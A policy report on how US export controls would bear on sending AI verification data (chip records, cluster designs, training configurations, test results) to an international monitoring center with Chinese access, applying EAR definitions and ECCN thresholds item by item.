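# Export controls as a barrier to sharing AI monitoring data with rival states

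## AI monitoring data and the reach of export law

Export controls are laws that restrict sending goods, software and technical information to foreign countries or foreign nationals. Governments developed them mainly to control weapons and the civilian products that help to make weapons. Since October 2022 the United States has extended its controls in stages, mainly against China, to the advanced chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

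Proposed international agreements on AI depend on rival states sharing information. If two states promised to limit the size of the AI systems they train, or to test them before release, each would want evidence that the other was keeping its word, and most of that evidence is inside the other's data centers. This report calls such evidence *monitoring data*, meaning information on chips, clusters (large groups of linked chips), training runs and models collected to check compliance with an AI agreement. Proposals differ on who would hold this data, so the report uses *international center* for any body that would receive it, keep it and distribute it to member states.

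Some monitoring data describes advanced machines in detail, and US law can treat sending that description to China much as it treats sending the machine. Lawyers and officials have published little on exactly which AI monitoring data the rules cover. Most answers therefore come from applying the text of the rules to particular kinds of data, and a regulator or court could interpret the text differently.

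### What a monitoring system would collect

Three reports from 2024 and 2025 work out what states would have to monitor, and all three start with the chips. Building an AI system takes data, algorithms and computing power, but only computing power depends on physical objects that an inspector can count. Harack, Trager and colleagues give this as the main reason to build verification around hardware in their University of Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*.

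The first task is to find the chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centers, because the supply chain is narrow and developers may soon be able to spread one training run over many sites. Inspectors could visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, they could verify a chip's rough location by having it answer signals from servers around the world, since the delay in each reply limits how far away the chip can be. Both methods require records of which chips exist, who owns them and where they are.

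The second task is to show that the known chips are not doing something forbidden. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. A data center keeps a register of what its chips did, a verifier confirms as many entries as possible, and the data center then argues that the hours left over are too few for a violation. In outline the arithmetic is simple. A cluster of N chips has N × T chip-hours available over a period of T hours. If the verifier has confirmed V of them, the hidden computation can amount to at most

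(N × T − V) × 3,600 × p × u

operations, where p is the number of operations a chip performs per second at its peak and u is the share of that peak that a real training run reaches.

Suppose, for illustration, that the company has 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that the agreement forbids any undeclared training run of 10²⁶ operations. Over 90 days, the chips have 216 million chip-hours. If a training run reaches 40 percent of peak speed, a forbidden run would take about 69 million chip-hours, so the company would have to account for a little over two-thirds of the total to rule one out. If good engineering could raise the speed to 50 percent of peak, a forbidden run would take only 56 million chip-hours, and the company would have to account for about three-quarters.

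The verifier therefore needs more than a chip count. The share of peak performance that a cluster can reach depends on the network between the chips, the model and the software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists as an unsolved research problem how to estimate, from a workload and a cluster's specifications, the best utilization the cluster could achieve and the corresponding physical signature, such as power use. Leftover hours also add up across sites. Scher and Thiergart mention collections of around 5,000 chips that could together carry out a large run, and think it may be necessary to monitor fairly small data centers for that reason.

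Confirming an entry in the register takes closer access still. Baker and colleagues describe three technical routes:

- chips with built-in security features could log traces of their own activity;
- devices on the network could intercept the data that chips exchange and compare it with the declared work;
- power meters and similar sensors could estimate how much computing took place in total, while a trusted cluster reruns part of the declared work to see whether it gives the declared result.

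Rerunning part of a training run requires the code, the training data and a saved copy of the model from the point where the rerun begins. Scher and Thiergart also raise the possibility of placing a secure processor beside each chip to save snapshots of the chip's memory. A verifier with all of this would have most of what a competitor needs to copy the model.

Finally, a state may want tests to prove that a rival's model lacks some dangerous ability, and it then has to know that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the test inside a sealed area of the chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. Baker and colleagues also rely on whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work.

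Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data center computations, but could after about five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the chip-based and sensor-based methods until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart say, however, that physical inspections to count chips could begin immediately, given access. Any early system would probably rely on declarations, visits and interviews, with logs and snapshots added later, if at all.

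Sorted by content, the data that these methods need fall into seven classes.

| | Class of data | What a company might report | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip production, ownership and location records | Serial numbers, buyers, transfers, site addresses | Whether chips have gone missing |
| 2 | Cluster totals | Chip count, peak compute, power draw | The most that a site could compute |
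| 3 | Cluster design | Network layout, link speeds, cooling | How much of the peak is reachable, and whether the site could join others in one run |
| 4 | Training declarations | Start and end dates, total compute | Whether a declared run stays within an agreed limit |
| 5 | Training configurations | Architecture, settings, code, data mix, hardware layout | Whether a rerun gives the declared result |
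| 6 | Logs, weight snapshots and model weights | Records of chip activity, copies of the model saved during training, the finished model | Whether the chips did the declared work |
| 7 | Evaluation and incident reports | Test results and methods, accounts of failures | Whether a model meets agreed conditions |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and together with the code they make up a working model. The engineering detail increases unevenly down the table. Cluster totals and training declarations may be a few figures on one page, while a full account of a cluster's design can include drawings and part specifications.

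All three reports also look for ways to collect data without giving it to every member state. Baker and colleagues want to check models, data and code while keeping them safe from theft. Harack and colleagues describe a transparency-security tradeoff, in which the openness that would prove compliance may also make a state less secure. One scheme in their report combines special-purpose hardware in each data center with a jointly checked data center that runs the sensitive comparisons. In principle, the international center could then receive confirmation that the declared run matches the logs without seeing the logs themselves.

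### How AI data differs from seismic readings

An international center of this general kind already operates in Vienna. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, although not yet in force, provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world. Some stations record tremors in the ground or sound waves in the oceans or atmosphere, and others filter the air for the radioactive particles and gases that a nuclear explosion releases. The stations send their readings to the Vienna center, called the International Data Centre, which gives member states the raw data and its own analyses. The United States and China have signed the treaty but not ratified it, and both can receive the data.

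A seismic reading records how the ground moved. It contains almost nothing about how to build a warhead, or about any machine other than the seismometer. Radioactive debris is a partial exception because it can reveal something about a weapon's design. American analysts concluded from the fallout of China's first nuclear test, in 1964, that the bomb had used enriched uranium. But nobody needed an export license for that information, because the wind carried the debris across the border.

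Outside observation reveals very little about a training run. Satellites can photograph a data center and its cooling plant, and analysts can estimate its power supply, but neither method shows what the chips are computing. Harack and colleagues conclude that checks a state can make alone are of limited use here. They see more promise in cooperative verification, in which the state under scrutiny supplies the evidence itself. The data center's owner then deliberately sends monitoring data abroad on a schedule.

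AI monitoring data also differs in content. A cluster's power draw is a physical reading, similar to a seismic trace. Its network layout and cooling design are part of what an engineer would need to build a second cluster like it, and the cluster consists of chips that the United States restricts. Logs and training configurations go further and describe how to use such a machine well. The Vienna arrangement can entitle every member to all the raw data because that data is mostly about rock, water and air. A treaty drafter who copied this rule for AI would be applying it to data that could help members build and run similar clusters.

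### The US-China dialogue of 2026

The United States and China have started to talk about AI risk, though on a much smaller scale than the verification reports imagine. A first dialogue took place in September 2026 within the two countries' trade consultations, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during a state visit by President Xi Jinping to Washington, the two governments agreed to make the dialogue a standing one and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ slightly. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", the Chinese State Council that it would take place in November. (The American text speaks of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's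 name for AI.)

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest public account of the agenda on November 10. He said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, and he confirmed the direct channel for serious incidents. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reproduces his remarks. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that there was no public information on who would staff the channel or what steps would follow an alert.

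President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more communication and coordination against safety risks. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump spoke at the summit against global rules that might hold AI back.

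Neither account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions a session of the AI dialogue. On November 24, a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece on what the dialogue should cover next, still described the dialogue as set for November. Whether it took place is unconfirmed. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Testing practices and incident alerts are both forms of evaluation and incident reports. The published wording of the September agreement and the accounts of the Shenzhen meeting contain nothing on sharing chip records, cluster data or training declarations. For now, then, export controls are mostly an obstacle to a system that states have not agreed to build. They could still hinder even a modest exchange of testing practices, because a description of how to test an advanced model is also technical information.

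### US export controls in outline

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US export rules for civilian and dual-use products (those with both civilian and military uses). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Separate regulations cover arms.

An exporter starts with the control list, a catalog of goods, software and information. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). The first digit gives the field (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter gives the kind of item (A for equipment, D for software, E for information). Advanced AI chips, for example, fall under ECCN 3A090, and computers that contain them fall under 4A090. ECCN 3E001 covers certain information for developing or producing listed electronics. Many products are subject to the EAR but do not appear on the list. They are labeled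 EAR99 and usually need no license, unless the recipient or the intended use triggers a separate rule.

If an item has an ECCN, whether its export needs a license depends on that ECCN and the destination country. BIS sorts countries into groups. The most important group for AI monitoring is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China and, for export-control purposes, Hong Kong. A license is an individual permission from BIS, normally for a stated item, recipient and use, and BIS can refuse it or attach conditions. Bessent said in November that Nvidia's H200, by then a second-tier chip, was still the most advanced one that Chinese buyers could get under license. The EAR also contain license exceptions, which allow exports without an application if certain conditions hold.

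These rules change often. A new BIS rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that exporters now need a license if they know that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides computing power above a set threshold to companies headquartered in Country Group D:5 or Macau. The rule thus reaches customers who only use the chips over the internet. BIS (2026) stated in its announcement that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Treasury Secretary Bessent has been the public voice of the AI dialogue with China.

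Export law covers information as well as goods. The EAR calls this information "technology", which roughly means the know-how for making or running an item. A company can export it by email, by upload or in conversation. If a company in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese employee there, the rules generally count that as an export to China. In one enforcement case, the manufacturer 3D Systems agreed in 2023 to pay BIS about $2.8 million over conduct that included sending design drawings to China to get price quotes.

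The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the penalties. A person who willfully breaks the rules faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty per violation is either twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum, whichever is greater. The Act set that sum at $300,000, and inflation adjustments had raised it to $374,474 by January 2025. BIS can impose a civil penalty on a company that did not know it was breaking the rules. It can also bar a violator from exporting, which may be worse than a fine for a chip or cloud company.

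The verification reports treat export controls mainly as rules about hardware. Scher and Thiergart consider them helpful because keeping chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that have to take part in monitoring. Baker and colleagues suggest that good verification could one day allow the United States to relax its bans, because it could then check how a buyer uses exported chips. Both points are reasonable, but the monitoring reports sent back from the data centers are also cross-border transfers, and the EAR apply to those too.

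Protecting data against theft also doesn't settle its legal status, because what companies keep secret and what export law controls overlap only partly. A company may care little who learns how its cooling loops run, but the loops might still fall under an entry on the list. Finished model weights are among the most closely guarded things an AI company owns, yet the November rule deleted ECCN 4E091, the entry that BIS had created for them in January 2025.

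### A company that reports to the center

For example, a US company might own a cluster of 100,000 advanced AI chips. An agreement among the United States, China and other states would require the company to report to an international center. The center would have Chinese nationals on its staff, and every member state would have access to the data it holds.

When the cluster opens, the company files the serial numbers of its chips and the address of the site. It reports the chip count, peak compute and power draw every month, and describes the network and cooling so that analysts can judge how much of that peak a training run could reach. Before a large run, it declares the dates and the total compute. If the center wants to confirm the declaration, the company supplies the training configuration, then logs and perhaps a few weight snapshots. The company sends test results when the model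 is ready, and an incident report if something goes wrong.

Each of these files may count as exported more than once, first when the company sends it to the center, again when a Chinese analyst there opens it, and again when an official in Beijing downloads it. If a file contains controlled technology, each step could need a license unless an exemption covers it. The company also cannot assume the agreement protects it, because a promise between governments does not by itself change the EAR.

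Regular reporting can multiply the penalty for a single mistake. Suppose the company misjudges one data feed and uploads it daily for a year without the license it needed. If BIS counted every upload as a violation, the fixed civil maximum would come to nearly $137 million at the 2025 rate. BIS often settles for much less than the maximum, but a careful legal department would still hold back any file it was unsure about, and withholding many files would weaken the monitoring system. The company's lawyers would have to review the monthly report item by item, and of the figure "100,000 chips" and the wiring plan for those chips, one may well need a license while the other does not.

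## When facts about chips and clusters are controlled technology

The company's report includes a chip count and a wiring plan for the same machine, but only the wiring plan would help a reader build another one. The EAR make roughly this distinction. Under the control list, information needs a license for China only if it is "technology" in the legal sense, it is "required" for an item on the list, and the relevant entry covers what the information is for, whether that is developing, producing or using the item. The classifications below are readings of the text, not BIS rulings.

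### Is it technology at all?

BIS's *Part 772*, which contains the EAR's definitions, defines technology as information necessary for developing, producing, using, operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling or refurbishing an item. The information can take any form, including a blueprint, a table of figures, a conversation or something an engineer notices while walking past a rack.

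Information counts as technology only if it is "necessary" for an activity the definition lists, such as production or operation. A rival might find it useful to know that a company owns 100,000 chips, but no engineer needs that number to make a chip or run one. The current definition is somewhat broader than the one BIS quoted in a 2014 letter, which began with "specific information" and named only development, production and use. The current one drops "specific" and separately names six more activities, including operation, so information necessary for operation alone can now be technology.

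Information outside the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, except for the rules against taking part in foreign boycotts, according to a note to section 734.3(b)(3) in BIS's *Part 734*. A company would rather show that its power readings are not technology than show that they are unlisted technology (EAR99), because rules about particular recipients and uses can still apply to EAR99 technology.

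### The narrow meaning of "required"

Information that meets the first test is subject to the list's license requirements only if it is also "required" for a listed item. The EAR use "required" only for the information "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions", not for everything a manufacturer needs.

BIS explains this with an imaginary product X, which is controlled if it operates at 400 megahertz or more. Production technologies A, B and C together can reach 399 megahertz at most. When a manufacturer adds technologies D and E, the product reaches 400 megahertz. D and E are required technology because they are peculiarly responsible for the controlled speed. A, B and C are not required technology, even though the manufacturer still uses them to make X.

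The distinction matters for AI clusters because most of a cluster is ordinary engineering. A cluster needs concrete floors, electrical transformers and backup generators, but so does any large data center, and none of these is specific to a listed chip.

Under the General Technology Note in BIS's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 774—General Technology and Software Notes*, required technology stays controlled even when someone applies it to a lesser product. If the manufacturer uses D and E to improve a 300-megahertz product, D and E still need whatever license they needed before. A chip company could not remove the controls on a design method by describing how it works on an older chip.

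Some entries on the list mention neither the General Technology Note nor the word "required", and in October 2013 an exporter asked BIS whether the narrow meaning applied to those too. In *Scope of the General Technology Note in the Export Administration Regulations* (2014), BIS confirmed that it applies to every ECCN that controls technology. This helps a monitoring system considerably, because it means no technology entry covers everything there is to know about a listed item.

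### Development, production and use

The technology entries differ in which activities they cover, and BIS defines the three main ones.

"Development" covers all the stages before serial production, including design research, prototypes and "configuration design, integration design, layouts". The inclusion of layouts complicates matters for anyone who has to report the layout of a cluster. "Production" covers the later stages, including manufacture, assembly, testing and quality assurance, so information on how a factory makes or tests its chips can qualify.

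The definition of "use" joins six elements with "and": operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. In 2005, on the advice of the Commerce Department's inspector general, BIS considered changing the "and" to "or", which would have brought an operating manual within the definition even if it contained nothing on repairs. Universities and companies objected, and BIS dropped the idea in 2006. It still treats information as "use" technology only if it covers all six elements. An entry that names some of the elements individually covers only those.

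The definition of technology, by contrast, joins its activities with "or". An explanation of how to operate a cluster is thus technology, and subject to the EAR, without being "use" technology under an entry that controls "use". This distinction is riskier to rely on when a company sends monitoring data every day. If the company reported operating settings in January, maintenance routines in March and repair procedures in June, BIS might consider the reports together, so it would be risky to assume that each would be judged separately.

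### The entries for AI chips and computers

ECCN 3A090 covers advanced chips and the fast memory that goes with them. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, contains the current thresholds. They rest on a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip works on. A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits, in square millimeters.

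The chips in the earlier example perform 10¹⁵ operations per second. If that figure refers to 16-bit numbers, their TPP is 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. Nvidia's H200, the chip that Chinese buyers can get under license, has a TPP of about 15,800.

| Entry | What it covers | License for China |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | Chips with TPP of 4,800 or more, or with TPP of 1,600 or more and density of 5.92 or more | Yes |
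| 3A090.b | Chips with TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92, or with TPP of 1,600 or more and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 | Yes |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter | Yes |
| 4A090 | Computers, assemblies and components containing chips that meet 3A090.a or 3A090.b | Yes |
| 3E001 | Technology required to develop or produce the chips and memory in 3A090, among other electronics | Yes |
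| 4E001 | Technology required to develop, produce or use the computers in 4A090, among others | Yes |

3A090 doesn't cover chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers unless their TPP is 4,800 or more. Some products that contain listed chips are classified under a different number, for instance because they also encrypt data, and BIS lists these in paragraphs ending in .z.

BIS has expanded the controls in the table in steps. BIS (2024) added the memory paragraph and extended 3E001 to match. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule extended the controls on the most powerful chips and computers beyond the limited set of countries they had applied to. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. China was already under the license requirement, so neither the rule nor the announcement changed the requirements for sending data there.

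The 400-megahertz reasoning also applies to these thresholds. Suppose a designer can make a chip with 800 square millimeters of advanced logic and a TPP of 2,300. Its density is about 2.9, and it falls outside 3A090. A new circuit arrangement then raises the TPP to 2,400 on the same area. The density is now 3.0 and the chip meets 3A090.b, so the new arrangement is required technology under 3E001, but the methods the designer used to reach 2,300 are not.

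Only the entry for computers, 4E001, covers "use", so instructions for running a bare chip fall outside 3E001. A complete set of instructions for running, servicing and refurbishing an AI server might fall under 4E001 if any of it were peculiarly responsible for what puts the server on the list. That would be difficult to show, because a server is on the list for the chips inside it, and maintenance doesn't change which chips it has.

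### Serial numbers, totals and dates

The first four classes of monitoring data can now go through the test one item at a time.

| Data | Class | Likely result for China | What decides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial numbers, buyers, transfers, site addresses | 1 | Outside the EAR | Nobody needs them to make or run a chip |
| Number of chips produced | 1 | Outside the EAR | An output figure contains no method |
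| Fabrication recipe | 1 | License | Production technology under 3E001 |
| Chip count and peak compute | 2 | Outside the EAR | Multiplication of public figures |
| Monthly power draw | 2 | Outside the EAR, at worst EAR99 | Whether a total is "necessary" for installation |
| Network layout | 3 | Summary probably free, full plan uncertain | Whether a cluster counts as one computer |
| Interconnect design | 3 | Uncertain | Which device the design describes |
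| Cooling design | 3 | Mostly EAR99 | Whether it is peculiar to listed hardware |
| Start and end dates, total compute | 4 | Outside the EAR | They describe an event |

Ownership and location records are the clearest example of information that isn't controlled technology. A serial number identifies a chip as a license plate identifies a car. Someone with the serial number and address of every AI chip in the United States would know a great deal about American computing power, but not how to reproduce it. The government might have security reasons to keep such a register from China, but it would have to rely on other laws to do so.

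Production records need more care, because a factory's files mix results with methods. To check how many chips a factory has made, an analyst could multiply the number of silicon wafers it has processed by the number of chips on each wafer and by the share that work. If 10,000 wafers hold 60 large chips each and 70 percent of those work, the factory has made 420,000 working chips. Nobody could learn how to make a chip from these numbers alone. That requires the recipe, which includes the machine settings, the order of the steps and the materials. A recipe that lifts a chip over a 3A090 threshold is a clear example of "required" production technology. Test limits and defect maps are closer to the recipe than to the count, because engineers use them to improve the process. This technical information belongs to the chip designer and the factory, and the data center owner usually has none of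 it, so a monitoring center that asks only for totals has little reason to receive it.

A cluster's peak compute is the number of chips multiplied by the manufacturer's advertised figure for each chip. Power draw, however, is measured, and a government lawyer could argue that the figure is necessary for installation because nobody can plan a cluster without knowing how much electricity it needs. If the 100,000-chip site reported a monthly average of 140 megawatts, that would be 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the servers, network and cooling. A planner in China could use that number, but could also estimate it from public specifications. Even if BIS accepted the lawyer's argument, the figure would be EAR99 because it is not peculiarly responsible for the performance of a listed chip or computer.

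A training declaration can reveal how efficiently the company uses its chips. If the company declares that it performed 10²⁶ operations in 25 days on all 100,000 chips, anyone can compare this with the theoretical maximum for the period, 2.16 × 10²⁶, and conclude that the run reached about 46 percent of peak speed. A competitor would like to know that figure, but the declaration would not show how the company achieved it, and the definition of technology covers only the how. The list also no longer has an entry for trained models, so a declaration about training one cannot be required for a listed model.

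### Network, interconnect and cooling

Cluster design is hard to classify because each of the three documents a company might send (a network plan, a device design and a cooling design) can be a sketch or a set of working drawings.

The legal status of a network layout depends on whether the listed item is each server or the whole cluster. A server with eight advanced chips is plainly a computer under 4A090, and a cluster of 100,000 chips contains 12,500 such servers. If each server is a complete item, the network plan explains how to connect finished products and is at most information for installing and operating them. If the whole cluster is one computer, the plan is part of its design and looks very much like the "configuration design" and "layouts" that count as development, which 4E001 covers.

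The definitions partly support the second reading. BIS defines a "system" as any combination of items that operate together to perform a function. It defines a "supercomputer" as a computing system of at least 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet, and a note describes it as thousands of closely coupled cores connected by networking technology. The EAR therefore already treat networked machines as one computer in some places. But BIS marks the supercomputer definition as applying to parts 734 and 744, which cover jurisdiction and end uses, and 4A090 does not depend on it.

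BIS also controls the design of whole sites in some cases. *Part 742* requires a license for technology for factories that make certain precursors of chemical weapons, including "overall plant design," the procurement of equipment and the supervision of construction. The entries for AI chips and computers have no such language for data centers, which is a fair argument for treating the server, rather than the whole data center, as the listed item.

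The word "required" also favors the company. A computer comes under 4A090 because one of its chips passes a threshold, and the quality of the network around the chip doesn't affect whether it passes. But BIS states in a note to the definition that characteristics and functions count as well as numerical performance. In its example, any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" is required, however minor. By analogy, a method that engineers use only to join advanced AI chips into one machine might be peculiar to the listed computer. This argument applies more strongly to a full plan with port maps, cable lengths and routing rules for a specific AI server than to a diagram of a standard network.

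A verifier may not need a cluster's full network plan. In 2024 Meta published the layout of the cluster of about 24,000 chips it used to train its Llama 3 models. The chips sat in eight groups of 3,072, with full-speed connections inside each group and one-seventh of that capacity between groups. A verifier could learn a good deal from these facts about how well a large training run could use the cluster, and a company could report the same facts about its own network without sharing the drawings.

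Interconnect design differs from layout because it concerns the devices that carry the data, including some circuits on the AI chip itself. The first version of 3A090, from October 2022, covered chips that passed a processing threshold and could also move at least 600 gigabytes per second in and out. Know-how for reaching that transfer rate was then peculiarly responsible for a controlled performance level. A year later, BIS replaced that version with the simpler paragraphs .a and .b, which do not test transfer speed, as set out in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The same circuit design is now less closely linked to the listed performance, although a chip designer would still be unwise to send it to China without asking BIS.

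Whether facts about equipment outside the chip are controlled depends on the device. ECCN 4A003 has long covered equipment specially designed to combine the performance of several computers through external links faster than 2 gigabytes per second. A 400-gigabit link, common in AI clusters, carries 50 gigabytes per second. But the entry excludes internal connections, passive cables and the network controllers inside computers, and there is a good argument that an ordinary switch that could equally carry web traffic is not specially designed for this purpose. Other high-speed interconnect devices fall under 4A994, which BIS controls only for anti-terrorism reasons and which by itself requires no license for China. A company that reports link speeds and switch models reveals little. Before sending the design of a custom switch, it has to work out which entry covers the switch.

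Cooling is probably the easiest of the three. The eCFR lists one cooling technique by name, in ECCN 3A003: sealed systems that spray an insulating liquid onto electronic components. Most large AI clusters instead pump liquid through metal plates attached to the chips, which does not fit that description. (Even for spray systems, the company would have to check the technology entry, since 3E001 has carried a note excluding 3A003 technology.)

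Even if better cooling lets a listed chip run faster, it makes no difference under the control list, because TPP is a theoretical maximum that BIS takes from the manufacturer's highest advertised figure. A data center's pumps, pipes and heat exchangers, and the information on how to build them, are therefore likely to be EAR99. Drawings of the cooling plate that sits on a particular chip are less certain, because they can show how the manufacturer mounts the chip and where the chip produces heat. Such details may belong to the production technology of the server.

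A company that was still unsure could ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion. BIS took more than five months to issue its letter on the meaning of "required". If an agreement called for monthly reports, companies would need answers about the standard reporting forms before the first report was due. Part 734 also bars a company from relying on either kind of answer as a determination that its information is subject to the EAR.

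### Published data, open research and system descriptions

Part 734 excludes some information from the EAR even though it meets the definition of technology, and three of these exclusions could matter for cluster data.

Unclassified technology is "published" once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Posting it on an open website is enough. Meta's network layout qualifies, and a separate exclusion covers design details that appear in a published patent. In October 2024 Nvidia announced that it would share parts of its GB200 rack design, including cooling specifications, with the Open Compute Project, an industry body that publishes hardware designs. Anything the public can freely download from such a body needs no license for China, even if it was unclear whether the same material needed one before publication.

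A confidential declaration does not qualify for this exclusion. If only member states can open the file and they must keep it secret, it is not available to the public, however many governments have it. The EAR treat some manuscripts as published before they appear, when an author sends them to journal reviewers or conference organizers and intends them to become public. An international center that stores the files is not a journal reviewer or a conference organizer. If the center later published a yearly total for each country, the exclusion would cover the total from then on, but not the site reports behind it.

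The exclusion for fundamental research covers results in science, engineering or mathematics that researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, if they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. A company that runs a commercial cluster and logs its power draw is not doing research in this sense. Even in research, technology becomes subject to the EAR once the researcher or company decides to keep it restricted.

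The research exclusion could still help to build the monitoring system. American and Chinese scientists could work together on estimating a cluster's best possible utilization, one of the open problems that Baker and colleagues list, as long as they were free to publish their findings. A company sponsoring the work could check the draft for its own secrets without losing the exclusion. But it could not rely on the exclusion to give the scientists controlled designs, because the exclusion covers only the results of the research.

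"Non-proprietary system descriptions" sound like the best fit for a declaration, but BIS lists them without defining them. The separate US arms regulations have a similar exclusion for general system descriptions and basic marketing information. If BIS reads its term the same way, a page describing a site with 12,500 liquid-cooled servers on a standard network would qualify, but a page of dimensions and settings would not. A company that stamps its declaration "trade secret" to keep it from competitors will struggle to argue that the contents are non-proprietary. It could avoid this by putting the general description in an open document and the sensitive figures in a separate file, and claiming the exclusion only for the first.

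### Spacecraft telemetry

BIS includes one kind of operating data in its list of exclusions, telemetry as defined in Note 2 to Category 9, Product Group E of the control list. Telemetry here means the readings that a spacecraft and its ground stations exchange. This exclusion is the closest thing in the EAR to a rule on monitoring data.

The exclusion grew out of a long dispute over satellites. Two American satellite makers helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches in the 1990s, and Congress responded by placing all commercial satellites on the State Department's arms list from 1999. American manufacturers complained that they were losing business. A 2013 law allowed the president to move satellites off that list, and in 2014 BIS took over most commercial ones under new entries. Satellite operators routinely share readings with foreign customers and ground stations, so they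 needed to know whether each transmission would count as an export of spacecraft technology, and Note 2 established that it would not.

The note exempts data limited to the health, status, measurements or raw sensor output of a spacecraft and its parts. Its examples include temperatures, voltages, battery charge, position and unprocessed images. Converting the raw signal into readable units does not end the exemption. The note does not exempt classified information, or source code and commands that control the spacecraft.

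An AI cluster produces much the same kind of readings as a spacecraft. Its sensors record temperature, current, power and faults, and an engineer could not learn from these how to design the hardware. The BIS note covers only spacecraft, so a cluster owner cannot claim it and can only argue from its reasoning. BIS presented the note as clarifying that such readings are not technology for the purposes of Category 9. The owner could argue that a server's temperature is no more necessary for building a server than a battery's voltage is for building a satellite. A government lawyer could reply that BIS wrote an exclusion for one industry and left every other industry to the general test.

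The satellite analogy also weakens as the readings become more detailed. A satellite's battery voltage reveals little beyond the state of the battery, however often the satellite sends it. A cluster's monthly power total also reveals little. But if every switch in the cluster reported its traffic each second, an engineer could work out which chips exchange data, how the company wired them together and how it divided the training run among them. Although each number would still be a raw measurement of the equipment's status, together they would amount to the network plan, and the company would have to classify the feed as it would the plan itself.

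## Training configurations, model weights and test results

The control list has entries for the machine that a wiring plan describes, but since November 2026 it has had none for models. The files that the company sends once training begins mostly describe a model, so much of what AI companies guard most closely is unlisted. However, a single page of test results can fall under the strictest US rules. The classifications below again apply the text of the rules to cases on which no agency has ruled.

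### Training configurations

To rebuild a model, an engineer would need its architecture (how many layers it has and how they connect), its hyperparameters (settings the developers choose, such as how far the model adjusts after each batch of data), the training code, the mix of data and the way the developers divided the run among the chips. Because this information is necessary for developing the model, it is probably technology in the legal sense. The model need not be a physical product. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the Export Control Reform Act defines technology by reference to commodities, software and other technology.

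A training configuration is probably subject to the EAR, unlike the start and end dates of the run. But a general-purpose language model is not a listed item, so most configurations are not "required" technology and are likely to be EAR99.

In January 2020, BIS began to require a license for software specially designed to train neural networks to analyze satellite images and similar map data. It used 0Y521, a temporary category that lets it control an item quickly while it decides on a permanent entry. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use the same category for advanced AI models once it settles on technical thresholds. A new entry could also cover the technology for developing such models, and the export-control status of training configurations would then need to be reassessed.

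The answer changes if a configuration reveals how a listed chip or computer is designed. If the company reports that it split each layer of the model across the eight chips of a server and divided the data among its 12,500 servers, a reader learns how the company used the machine but very little about how to build one. If the file also names every port and cable, the company has to classify the file the same way as the network plan.

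Low-level code needs more care. Engineers write short programs, called kernels, that tell a chip exactly how to carry out a calculation. A good kernel might raise the real speed of a run from 40 to 50 percent of the peak. That gain is very valuable, but like better cooling, it does not bring any chip closer to a control threshold. If the engineers wrote the kernel using only the chip's public manuals, the kernel is probably EAR99.

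Some AI companies, however, design their own chips, and their code may include details of unreleased instructions or how the chip's memory works. If a designer could use those details to make another chip exceed a threshold, they are development technology under 3E001. The list also covers software specially designed for developing such chips and computers. If a company sent the center a simulator so that analysts could estimate how fast its cluster can train models, it would have to check whether its chip designers had built the simulator for their own work.

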